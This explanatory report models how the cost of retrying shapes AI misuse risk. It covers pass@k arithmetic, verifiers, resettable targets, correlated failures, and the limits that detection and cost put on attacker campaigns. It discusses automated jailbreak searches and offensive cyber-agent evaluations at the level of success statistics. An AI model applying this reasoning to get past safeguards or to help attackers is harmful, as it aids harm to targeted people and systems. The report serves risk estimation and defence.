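# The cost of trying again: digital and physical steps on AI-enabled paths to harm

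## Attempts, pathways and the price of trying again

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping to produce a dangerous pathogen. AI developers, government institutes and specialist firms try to estimate how much a given model would help with this. They mostly run evaluations, in which a model, or a person working with one, tries a task under controlled conditions while evaluators count the successes. This count is only part of an estimate, because someone who fails can often try again, and how often depends on the money, materials and time each try takes. Rerunning an AI agent (a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools) against a copy of a computer system may cost about ten dollars. Repeating failed laboratory work takes materials and days or weeks.

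### Pathways and threat models

A harm pathway is the sequence of steps an actor must complete to cause a given harm. Someone who wants to extort a company through its network must get in, reach the critical machines and take control of the data, and the extortion fails if any step fails. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break pathways into steps small enough for an expert to put a probability on each. They acknowledge that small steps are easier to estimate, but that a detailed breakdown leaves out routes nobody thought to write down.

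A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about who the actor is, what they want, what resources they have and which pathway they follow. Murray and colleagues combined standard lists of actors, targets and types of attack to produce 560 candidate threat models for cyberattacks alone, then narrowed them to the plausible and important ones.

The actor matters as much as the AI model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats a capability as dangerous only when it weakens a constraint in a credible pathway for a specified actor. The difficulty of trying again is one such constraint. A hobbyist and a state agency can have the same chance of success at the same step, but the agency can keep going after a hundred failures and the hobbyist after perhaps three.

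### Two meanings of "attempt"

In tests of software attacks, an attempt is usually one run of an AI agent, which works until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget. Evaluators run the agent several times because its output varies. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is a typical case. The institute gave Anthropic's model ten attempts at a simulated attack on a corporate network, each with a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The model completed the attack in three of the ten attempts. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the same work.

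*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses "attempt" for something far larger. Its "misuse attempt" is a novice with less than $30,000 spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm along a pathway. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for something in between. It counts attack attempts per actor per year, each of which is a complete attack with several stages.

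An attempt here means one try at one step, such as one agent run or one pass through a laboratory task. A campaign is everything one actor does along a pathway until success, exhaustion or arrest. Clymer and colleagues use "attempt" for something close to a campaign, which may contain hundreds of attempts in the narrow sense.

Confusing a single run with an extended effort leads people to underestimate or overestimate the risk. Suppose an evaluator finds that an agent needs around 90 runs to get through a step, at ten dollars a run. The step costs about $900, but a reader who pictures each run as a two-week effort will conclude that it takes three and a half years and that no novice would persist. The opposite mistake is to count retries twice. In Clymer and colleagues' model, the chance of success rises with the time an actor puts in, so it already includes repeated tries. Allowing the actor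 another 90 tries on top of that figure overstates the risk.

### Success per attempt and success within k attempts

The per-attempt success rate, p, is the probability that a single attempt at a step succeeds. The attempt count, k, is the number of attempts that an evaluation allows or a threat model assumes. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

A model can look different on p and on pass@k. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both kinds of figure for an automated search for ways past a model's safeguards, which are the developer's barriers to misuse, such as refusals and filters. In subjects including cyber and influence operations, individual attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could still get past the safeguards in most scenarios. In biology and chemistry, attempts also rarely succeeded, and the search got past the safeguards in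 fewer than half of the scenarios.

The arithmetic that links p to pass@k is short if every attempt has the same chance and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All k fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. At least one therefore succeeds with probability

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of a request that gets past a model's safeguards 1% of the time. In 90 tries, the chance of at least one success is about 60%, even though each try still has only a 1% chance. They add that real attempts may not follow this pattern, because an attacker may learn from failures and some requests are harder than others.

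To reach an overall chance of success s, the actor needs ln(1 − s) / ln(1 − p) attempts, rounded up, which is the same formula rearranged. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance when p is 10% and when it is 2%. The other entries below follow from the formula.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance within 10 attempts | Chance within 90 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance |
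|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 2% | 18% | 84% | 149 |
| 1% | 10% | 60% | 299 |

The average number of attempts needed for a success understates how many an actor should plan for. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the average is 100 attempts, but an actor who stops at 100 still has a 37% chance of having failed every time. Raising the chance of at least one success to 95% takes about 300 attempts.

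We can use the formula to calculate the effect of confusing attempts with campaigns. Suppose a pathway has a single hard step, an agent gets through it in 1% of runs, and five actors try each year. An analyst who counts one attempt per actor would put the chance that anyone succeeds in a year at about 5%, but if each actor makes 90 runs, the chance is about 99%.

Most pathways have several steps, and each step has its own k, the number of attempts the actor can make. Suppose a software step succeeds 1% of the time and the actor can try it 299 times, while a later laboratory step succeeds 10% of the time and the actor can try it twice. The actor has a 95% chance of completing the software step and a 19% chance of completing the laboratory step, which gives about an 18% chance of completing both. Unlimited software attempts would raise this to 19% at most. The laboratory step sets the limit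 because the actor can try it only twice, even though its success rate per attempt is ten times higher.

Evaluators never see p itself. They see some number of successes, c, in some number of runs, n, and putting c/n into the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. The usual remedy is an estimator that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, which *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) sets out as

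1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. This is the chance that k runs drawn at random from those on record include at least one success. For the three successes in ten that the AI Security Institute observed, it puts pass@3 at 71%, against 66% from the simple formula.

The estimator doesn't work when k, the number of tries, exceeds n, the number of runs. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a proof that fewer than k samples cannot give an unbiased estimate of pass@k. Ten runs can therefore support a figure for up to ten tries. Extending that figure to 90 tries depends on the assumption that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which readers should be told.

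A value of k also means little without the size of each attempt, because ten long attempts are a different test from ten short ones and cost more. In the AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security firm Irregular, success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the institute doubled the token budget per attempt. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the institute raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

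### What a retry can cost

The most obvious cost is money. At the 50-million-token limit, the institute paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* separates the shared cost of a set-up, which an actor pays once, from the cost of each further attempt, which includes failures and the work of checking whether an attempt succeeded. The price of a retry is the cost of that further attempt. An expensive laboratory may deter an actor from starting, but once it is built, the actor considers only the cost of the next round of work.

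Trying again also takes time, and an actor with plenty of money may still have to wait. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks with unlimited attempts at each. In practice, the schedule of 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks limited how often they could try. Only 5.2% of those with access to AI models and 6.6% of those with the internet alone finished the core sequence of tasks. The researchers provided the laboratory and its stock of materials, so participants avoided much of the expense of a retry outside a trial.

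A failed attempt can also leave traces that lead to the person who made it. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* describes operations against a specific live system in which a failure alerts the defenders or brings legal or political consequences. Evaluations often leave this risk out. The simulated network on which Claude Mythos Preview succeeded three times in ten had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off security alerts.

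Finally, a failed attempt can end the actor's opportunity, because the software's maker may patch the flaw or the AI company may close the account. Irregular notes that a failure can permanently close an attack path. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the hypothetical developer bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests and updates its safeguards against newly found evasions every 24 hours. This loss is separate from exposure, since a vendor can fix a flaw without learning who was trying to use it, and an actor can lose an account without hearing from the police. A larger budget can't restore a patched flaw, though it may pay for the search for another.

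An actor can sometimes trade one resource for another. Running twenty agents at once, for example, saves time but not money. Such trades are limited in a laboratory because cells in a dish grow at the same speed whatever the budget.

Which cost matters most depends on the setting:

- **Software attacks.** Money usually dominates where the actor can practise on a copy of the target or move on to another victim, though exposure takes over against a well-defended live system.
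- **Laboratory work.** Time dominates, with materials close behind.
- **AI safeguards.** Loss of the opportunity dominates, because the developer controls the account and can repair the weakness.

Repeated attempts in software can cost very little. Irregular gives the example of an agent that completes a task in 1% of runs at $1 a run, so a success costs $100 on average. It concludes that in some cases "the only remaining barrier is the cost of trying again".

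When an evaluation reports success within k tries, its relevance to a real actor depends on how closely k matches the number of tries that actor could make. Evaluators tend to choose k to suit their own budgets. Irregular puts the usual number of runs at a few dozen or a hundred, and the AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos Preview ten. If the novice with just under $30,000 spent all of it on agent runs at $10 each, it would buy about 3,000 attempts. For a step that succeeds once in a thousand runs, an evaluation with ten runs has a 99% chance of recording no success, while the novice has a 95% chance of getting through, assuming the runs are independent. If the target's owner notices and closes the route after twenty tries, the novice's chance falls to 2%.

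## When repeated attempts raise the chance of success

Three thousand agent runs give a novice a 95% chance of completing a step that succeeds one time in a thousand, but only under three conditions. The novice has to recognise the run that worked. The target has to return to its starting state after each failure, or the novice needs fresh copies of it. And the failures can't all have the same cause, because whatever stopped the first run would then stop the other 2,999. The simple formula for pass@k is reliable only when all three conditions hold, and many real steps fail at least one of them.

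### Telling success from failure

Retries help little without a verifier, which is a way to tell that an attempt has succeeded. A verifier may be a program that checks the result, a measurement, or simply the fact that a file opens. If one of 100 candidate results is correct and the actor cannot tell them apart, the chance of picking the right one is 1%, no better than with a single attempt.

Many cyber tasks have a nearly perfect verifier, a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that an intruder who gets into a restricted machine can see that the access works, and someone who breaks a cipher can read the message. Capture-the-flag challenges, the security puzzles that evaluators often give to AI agents, have the same property by design, because the solver succeeds only by finding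 a hidden string of text, the flag. Laboratory advice from an AI model is much harder to check, because only lab work can show whether it was right.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, examined what happens when the verifier makes mistakes. A false negative, where the verifier rejects a correct result, usually means the actor only has to try again. A false positive, where it accepts a wrong one, is worse because the actor stops searching, so allowing more attempts makes no difference.

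They tested this on two collections of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Each problem comes with a few automatic tests, which served as the verifier. The researchers then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to find out which accepted programs were correct. One problem called for a program that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote code that also dropped the decimal part of each number, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models produced false positives like this at a higher rate than stronger ones. Even with unlimited attempts, some of the weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison.

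An imperfect verifier limits how far repeated attempts can raise the chance of success. Stroebl and colleagues describe a mathematical model in which 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. Each attempt is correct 87% of the time on an easy task and 13% of the time on a hard one. The verifier accepts every correct answer and rejects 75% of wrong ones. They took these values from the results of one small AI model, Llama 3.1 8B. A single attempt is correct 56% of the time. An actor who kept trying would eventually solve every task with a perfect verifier, but with this one, an actor who stops at the first accepted answer is right 72% of the time, even with unlimited attempts.

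Accepted answers are also less reliable when they come from later attempts. With the same values, an answer that the verifier accepts on the first attempt is wrong about 16% of the time, while one it accepts on the third attempt, after rejecting two, is wrong 58% of the time. The verifier is as accurate as before, but most easy tasks are finished by then, and wrong answers are more common among the hard ones that remain.

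Whether this matters to an actor depends on how much a false positive sets them back. Stroebl and colleagues set the benefit of a correct program at 1 and varied the penalty for a wrong one that the verifier accepts. At a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. At a high enough penalty, it was zero. When the penalty was low, some models' false positive rates rose slowly enough to justify many more attempts. For someone following a harm pathway, the penalty is whatever they lose before they discover the mistake. If the next step is another quick piece of software, it will fail at once and so act as a second verifier, but if it takes weeks and scarce materials, one false positive can use up most of the campaign's time and supplies.

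Some cyber tasks lack a good verifier. Reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled version alone, is a hard case. For *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) had specialists write 19 programs from scratch, so that no AI model could have seen them in training. The study uses 262 versions of these programs, called instances, with different compiler settings and layers of protection. Each instance has six tasks, and an agent must complete all six to solve it. Agents get no feedback from the grader while they work.

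In tests without safeguards or a spending limit, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 88.0% of attempts. With four attempts per instance, it solved 99.2% of the 262 instances at least once. But on 69 instances it produced both right and wrong submissions, and identifying the right ones required the private grader. An actor who picked one of the four submissions at random would still succeed 88.0% of the time, and one who could partly check them would have a success rate between 88.0% and 99.2%. Spence and colleagues didn't test whether Astra could choose its own best submission, so it is unknown how much the three extra attempts would help a real user.

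An actor may also lack a clear idea of what counts as success. One group of tasks in the same benchmark involves cleaning up after a harmless imitation of malware without damaging the user's data. Adding one sentence explaining how the grader scores the clean-up raised Claude Opus 5.5's score per attempt across the whole benchmark from 76.3% to 82.1%. Claude Mythos 5.1's score changed little, from 53.3% to 53.9%.

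Evaluators need a verifier as much as actors do, and a lax one inflates pass@k. Nguyen and colleagues gave a small model, Llama 2, 50 harmful requests 100 times each without changing the wording. When any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, every request succeeded at least once. When a second AI model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing, 50% of the requests did. One of the researchers read the answers informally and put the share at about 42%. Some of the answers that had passed the phrase check were incoherent. With 100 answers per request, even a checker that rarely makes mistakes is likely to wrongly count at least one as a success.

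### Returning the target to its starting state

A resettable target is one the actor can restore to its starting state or copy, so a failed attempt leaves no trace. A stateful target is one that a failed attempt changes, for example by raising an alert. Wei and colleagues call these environments "non-stateful" and "stateful". Their non-stateful examples include a program file on the attacker's own machine, and their stateful examples include a login page that locks accounts after several failures and a server that blocks an address after a suspicious query.

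In a stateful environment, the attacker gets only one attempt (k = 1) and can improve the odds only by preparing beforehand. If the environment can be reset, the attacker can make as many attempts as the budget allows.

The researchers built an agent on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a 2024 model that anyone can download and modify. They tested it on three collections of capture-the-flag challenges: InterCode CTF, from a competition for high school students; NYU CTF, with 200 challenges from a university competition; and Cybench, with 40 challenges from four other competitions. They ran the agent 12 times on each task by default and calculated pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for k from 1 to 10. Success rose with k on all three collections, but each further attempt added less than the one before.

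Wei and colleagues then set a budget of eight hours' use of one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, at a cost of less than $36. They measured success on 36 InterCode tasks held back for testing. The unimproved agent solved 58% of these per attempt. The best use of the budget raised success by more than 40% relative to that baseline, to at least 81%, or about eight more tasks. Part of this gain comes from counting several attempts where the baseline counts one.

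These scores come from an old model and a small test set, and Spence and colleagues describe most challenges of this type as entry-level. The comparison between targets has held up better than the scores. The attacker had to use its computing budget before attacking a stateful target, either to retrain the model on its own successful runs or to search for a better way to organise the agent's work. Both took a great deal of computing relative to the gain. Against a resettable target, it could use the budget to make further attempts and revise the instructions after each failure, which worked better when the budget was small. Wei argues in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that evaluators should therefore assess the two environments separately.

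The rule that k equals 1 is a useful default, but it's too strict for many real targets. A login page may allow several failures before it locks. An attacker who doesn't need to hit a particular company can also move on to another that runs the same software, and Wei and colleagues themselves count multiple identical copies as resettable. If a type of system tolerates three failed attempts and 50 equivalent systems are in use, an actor who would be satisfied with any of them has 150 attempts, compared with three for an actor who needs a particular one.

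Password guessing can be hard to classify as stateful or resettable, and the paper includes examples of both. Guessing at a login page that locks after repeated failures is stateful. Guessing against scrambled passwords that the attacker already holds is resettable, since nothing counts the failures. Wei and colleagues also treat as resettable a well-known piece of malware that guesses passwords on network services. This is right only if those services don't react to repeated failures or the attacker has many services to choose from. An analyst therefore can't set k from the type of attack alone, because it depends on how the particular target behaves and whether the actor has alternatives.

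An actor facing a stateful target can also build a resettable copy of it. Wei and colleagues describe attackers who gather information about a system, imitate its behaviour and practise on the imitation. The practice attempts then cost almost nothing, and only the final one touches the real target. The benefit depends on how accurate the copy is. If an attack works on an inaccurate copy but fails on the live system, the actor discovers the false positive only during the real attempt.

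### Failures with a shared cause

An agent might succeed 10% of the time on each task in a set of ten. In another set of ten, it might always succeed on one task and never on the other nine. An evaluator who runs each task once would expect a 10% success rate on both sets. If the agent gets ten attempts per task, it solves an average of 65% of the first set but still only 10% of the second.

The simple formula gives 65% for both because it uses the average success rate. The correct calculation applies the formula to each task separately and then averages the results. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives it as

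pass@k = 1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)^k

where pᵢ is the success rate on task i. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) includes a proof that this can never exceed the figure from the simple formula. The same proof covers hidden conditions that several runs share, such as a flawed set of instructions that every run starts from. In either case the simple formula overstates the chance of at least one success in k attempts and understates the chance that all k succeed.

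The error can be large even when no task is impossible. Suppose the success rates in a collection of tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so the average is 50%. Ten attempts at a task with a 50% success rate would all fail about once in a thousand times. Across the whole collection, however, ten attempts would all fail on one task in eleven, and nearly all of those tasks would have success rates near the bottom of the range.

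*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* reports this pattern in real data from 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. On any single problem, each further attempt cut the remaining chance of failure by a constant factor. Averaged over the whole set, the failure rate fell far more slowly because a few very hard problems remained. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Its failure rate fell faster because it complied with every harmful request within the number of attempts allowed, so no very hard requests remained to slow the decline.

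Spence and colleagues report how often Astra solved each instance of the reverse-engineering benchmark, which allows a direct check. The last column below is calculated as if every attempt at every instance had an 88.0% chance of success, the average rate.

| Successes in four attempts | Instances observed | Instances expected if all attempts were alike |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 191 | 157 |
| 3 | 33 | 86 |
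| 2 | 23 | 18 |
| 1 | 13 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | fewer than 0.1 |

Astra solved 73% of instances on every attempt, compared with an expected 60%. It also had many more instances than expected at the bottom of the table. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends using the gap between the observed and expected all-success rates, here 13 percentage points, as a quick test of whether attempts are independent. The consequence is small for Astra because it usually solved even the hard instances within four attempts.

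The consequence is severe for weaker models. The figures below are for each model's highest setting, and the last column is again calculated with the simple formula.

| Model | Solved per attempt | Solved at least once in four | Expected if all attempts were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 68.7% | 96.2% |
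| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 61.8% | 95.5% |

Three extra attempts raised Mythos 5.1's success rate by 8 percentage points, compared with the nearly 42 points expected from the formula. The results for individual programs explain the gap. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in all 64 attempts on the benchmark's 16 versions of a file compressor written in the programming language Rust, and failed in all 64 attempts on its 16 versions of a game also written in Rust. Retrying therefore made no difference on either program, much as in the artificial example of tasks that an agent solves always or never.

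Astra, by contrast, succeeded in 36% of its attempts on the same game and solved 15 of the 16 versions at least once, slightly more than the formula predicts. An obstacle that stops one model every time may therefore stop another only some of the time, and retrying helps only the second model. These comparisons rest on a benchmark whose 262 instances all derive from 19 programs, so it provides much less independent evidence than 262 unrelated instances would.

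Work on ordinary software shows the same clustering. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports on coding agents that worked through chains of 20 programming requests, with eight attempts at each chain. The agents completed between 39% and 67% of chains per attempt, and between 60% and 84% within eight attempts. If the attempts had been independent, even an agent with the lowest rate, 39%, would have completed about 98% of chains within eight attempts. Every model failed every attempt on 19 of the chains.

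The evidence suggests that switching to another AI model helps an actor escape a shared cause of failure less than one would expect. When two models in the coding study both failed on a chain, they first went wrong at the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with 5.4% if the positions had been unrelated. So the difficulty sometimes lies in the task itself and affects a different model too.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports how often pairs of agents failed on the same mission. When two agents ran in series on the same model, one failed on 39.4% of missions and the other on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been unrelated. Using different models reduced this correlation but did not eliminate it. Even when agents worked in parallel on models from different companies, the odds that one failed were about 18 times higher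 when the other had failed.

A longer attempt can do more than several short ones when failures have a common cause. At its lowest reasoning-effort setting, Astra wrote about 21,000 tokens per attempt on the reverse-engineering benchmark. Four such attempts total about 83,000 tokens and solved 67.2% of instances at least once. One attempt at the highest setting took about 70,000 tokens and solved 88.0%. With a single long attempt, the actor also doesn't have to choose among four submissions.

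An actor also learns from failures how hard the task is likely to be. If success rates are spread evenly, as in the earlier example, an actor who knows nothing else starts with a 50% chance. After ten failures, the chance that the next attempt works is about 8%, because the task is probably one of the hard ones. In the collection where the agent either always or never solves a given task, a single failure shows that further identical attempts are useless. A sensible actor would stop or change the approach well before the budget ran out. A threat model that multiplies an average success rate by a large number of identical retries doesn't account for this.

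### Learning between attempts

So far, every attempt has been a fresh start. Real actors look at what went wrong and change something, which can raise p from one attempt to the next. If the chance of success is p₁ on the first attempt, p₂ on the second and so on, the chance of at least one success in k attempts becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

where each p is the chance given that all the earlier attempts failed. Small improvements add up quickly. If the chance starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point after each failure, ten attempts give a 49% chance of success, against 18% at a constant 2%.

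Wei and colleagues tested a simple form of learning in which the model rewrote its opening instructions after each failed run, using the record of that run and its earlier revisions. This takes one extra call to the model per attempt and no outside help. On the InterCode test tasks, it succeeded more often than the same number of plain repetitions, and it was the most effective of the five methods they compared within the small budget. They conclude that pass@k from plain repetitions understates what an attacker could do.

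Learning also makes the measurement harder. The usual estimator of pass@k treats runs as interchangeable, but they are not when each run depends on the one before. The evaluator has to run many complete sequences to get an equally precise figure.

An agent can keep working within a single run without learning from it. Wei and colleagues found that agents with a longer limit often got stuck and issued the same command over and over. A fresh start with different instructions can break such a loop. Retraining the model on 33 of its successful runs improved it after five passes. After ten passes, it did better on its first attempt at tasks in the collection it had trained on (a higher p), but worse when it had many attempts, because its solutions had become too alike and its failures more closely related.

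How fast an actor can learn depends on how much information each failure provides. A program that crashes on the actor's own machine leaves a record of where it failed, which an agent can use in the next run. A live system that refuses a connection provides almost no information and may also alert its owner. The owner can then learn from the failure too, which may lower p for the next attempt.

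## How money, time and detection limit the number of attempts

A campaign can end because money runs out, time runs out, or somebody notices it. A short formula for each limit lets an analyst calculate k, the number of attempts, from quantities that can be estimated separately. Like the simple formula for pass@k, these formulas assume that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, p. The example figures are invented to show the arithmetic unless a source is named.

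### Money

Let c be the cost of one attempt, including the cost of checking whether it worked. The first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so it costs on average

c / p

Evaluators estimate what Irregular calls the expected cost per success by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeeded. On two of Irregular's own cyber challenges, it came to $224 and $965.

Failures make up most of this cost. An agent stops when it reaches the goal but may run to its limit when it fails, so a successful run is often cheaper than a failed one. Suppose a success costs $3, a failure costs $4 and the success rate p is 2%. On average, 49 failures then precede each success and account for $196 of the $199 total.

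If each attempt costs $1 and has a 1% chance of success, a success costs $100 on average. Half of all actors would succeed for $69 or less, but a 90% chance of success takes $230 and a 99% chance takes $459. A campaign that must work therefore needs a budget of two to five times the average.

Many actors have less than the $100 that a success costs on average. With $50 each, they could make up to 50 attempts and would have a 39% chance of success. They would spend $39.50 on average, since some would succeed early and stop. Dividing $39.50 by the chance of success gives $100 again, because a spending cap lowers the chance of success and the average spending in the same proportion. The expected cost per success therefore describes a population of actors well, but estimating what one actor can do also requires knowing that actor's budget.

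On a pathway with several steps, the cost depends on whether a failure destroys earlier progress. Suppose the first step costs $10 an attempt and succeeds 1% of the time, so completing it costs $1,000 on average. The second costs $500 an attempt and succeeds 10% of the time, so completing it costs $5,000 on average. If the actor keeps the result of the first step after a failure at the second, the pathway costs $6,000 on average. If each failure at the second step uses up that result, the actor has to repeat the first step before trying again. Each attempt at the second step then costs an average of $1,500, including the first step, and the pathway costs $15,000 on average.

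An evaluation with no successes can't give an estimate of c/p, the expected cost per success, but it can give a lower bound. If n attempts all fail and n is large, p could be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level, so the expected cost per success could be as low as about a third of what the evaluator spent. Irregular points out that a task still unsolved after $10,000 of model use is very different from one abandoned after $2. For the first task, the lower bound is about $3,300 per success.

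### Time

Let T be the time available, t the time one attempt takes and m the number of attempts the actor can run at once. The number of attempts can't exceed

m × T / t

with T/t rounded down to a whole number. The time t has to include any wait for the result, since an actor who doesn't yet know that an attempt has failed has no reason to start again.

Suppose an actor has $3,000 and 30 days, and each attempt costs $10 and takes a day. The money would pay for 300 attempts, but there is time for only 30 in sequence. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 26% with 30 attempts, compared with 95% with 300. More money helps only if it pays for faster attempts or lets the actor run more of them at once.

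Running ten attempts side by side each day would bring the total to 300 in this example, but the actor would learn less from them. Attempts made at the same time can't use each other's results, so the actor has 30 chances to change the approach instead of 300. Attempts that share equipment or materials may also fail together.

Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, counts attempts in a similar way, multiplying the number of attackers by the number of attacks each can make in sequence, and considers what would happen if AI made both numbers much larger. If an attack has to pass n independent defences, and each lets it through with probability p, it succeeds with probability pⁿ. If each defence lets through 10% of attacks, adding a fourth defence to three lowers the success rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, so attackers need ten times as many attempts to succeed as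 often. Lohn concludes that a few more defences can offset an enormous increase in speed or numbers, provided that the defences are independent.

### Detection

The detection probability, d, is the chance that someone notices a failed attempt and ends the campaign, for example by blocking the route, arresting the actor or banning an account. An actor reaches the second attempt only by failing the first without detection. The probability of this is

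q = (1 − p)(1 − d)

The actor reaches the third attempt with probability q², the fourth with probability q³, and so on, and each attempt that takes place succeeds with probability p. Adding up these chances gives the probability of success within k attempts:

p(1 + q + q² + … + q^(k−1)) = p(1 − q^k) / (1 − q)

As k grows, q^k shrinks towards zero. Even with unlimited attempts, the actor's chance of success therefore can't exceed

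p / (1 − q) = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If p is 5% and d is 10%, ten attempts give a 27% chance of success, and unlimited attempts give 34%. Without detection, ten attempts would give 40%. The table shows how the result changes with d when p stays at 5%.

| Detection probability per failure | Chance within 10 attempts | Chance within 50 attempts | Chance with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 92% | 100% |
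| 1% | 39% | 80% | 84% |
| 10% | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

At d = 10%, the average campaign lasts about seven attempts, whatever the budget. When p is small, the upper limit on the chance of success is close to p/(p + d), so it depends on the ratio of p to d. A step that rarely succeeds is therefore very sensitive to detection. For the novice with 3,000 agent runs and a step that works one time in a thousand, a 1% chance of detection after each failure cuts the chance of success from 95% to about 9%.

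A route can also close for reasons unrelated to the actor, as when a software maker patches a flaw that someone else reported. If this happens with probability r after each failure, q becomes (1 − p)(1 − d)(1 − r). A 10% chance of a patch limits success as much as a 10% chance of detection, but after a patch the actor suffers no penalty and can start again elsewhere.

With p = 5% and d = 10%, the actor has a 34% chance of succeeding before being detected. Using only the average number of failures before a success gives too low a figure. That average is 19, and the chance of escaping detection through 19 failures is 13.5%. The shortcut gives the wrong answer because many successful campaigns succeed early, before detection has had much chance to end them.

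Lohn's model of attackers who learn uses this shortcut, which greatly understates the risk in Lohn's example. The model assumes that a defence stays broken once an attacker has beaten it, and that each attacker must get past all the defences without detection. The example has 100,000 attackers and 15 defences. Breaking each defence takes 20 attempts on average, and each attempt has a 5% chance of detection. Lohn puts the chance of at least one breach below 5%. Under the full formula, an attacker has a 51% chance of passing each defence undetected and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing all 15, so with 100,000 attackers a breach is about 99% likely. The paper's broader conclusion still holds, because each added defence roughly halves an attacker's chances, but bringing the risk below 5% would take 22 defences instead of 15.

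### When another attempt is worth making

So far, the actor has kept going for as long as possible. A person who weighs gains against losses may stop earlier or never start. Let V be the value of success to the actor and L the loss if a failed attempt leads to capture, both expressed in money. One more attempt brings an expected gain of pV. It costs c, and with probability (1 − p)d it also costs L. An actor who cares only about averages makes the attempt if

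pV > c + (1 − p)dL

Suppose V is $10,000, p is 5%, c is $10, d is 10% and L is $2,000. The expected gain is $500 and the expected cost is $10 + $190 = $200, so the attempt is worthwhile. It would stop being worthwhile if L rose above about $5,160.

Dividing both sides of the condition by p gives a comparison between V and the expected cost per success, which now includes losses from capture. In the example, that cost is $4,000, of which only $200 is spent on the attempts themselves. An evaluation that counts only computing costs would therefore greatly understate this actor's cost per success.

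The idea comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, proposed that a person commits an offence if its expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. By this reasoning, c should include whatever the actor gives up by spending time on the campaign. Becker counts psychological as well as monetary gains, so V can stand for revenge or an ideological aim. If an actor values the harm itself highly enough, the attempt will be worthwhile to them at any realistic L. The upper limit on success still applies to that actor because it depends only on d and p.

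Without detection, the condition reduces to pV > c. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) derives the same threshold differently. A rational attacker never puts in more effort than the gain divided by the cost per unit of effort, and doesn't attack at all if that maximum effort would produce less than one breach on average. If V is $10,000 and c is $10, an attacker would plan for at most 1,000 attempts, and an attack makes sense only if p is above 0.1%.

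The value of an attempt also depends on what defenders do in the meantime. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models an attacker and a defender who search for the same software flaw. The attacker does best to stop searching once the defender's rate of finding flaws, multiplied by the rate of repairing them, reaches a threshold. That threshold is higher when the flaw is worth more to the attacker and lower when searching costs more. Below the threshold, the attacker may at first search harder as the defender improves, but the chance of a compromise doesn't rise, so attack activity alone is a poor measure of whether a defence is working.

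In the condition above, d and L appear only as a product, so doubling either has the same effect on whether an attempt is worthwhile. But doubling d from 10% to 20% also lowers the upper limit on the chance of success from 34% to 21%, while doubling L doesn't change that limit for anyone who decides to go ahead.

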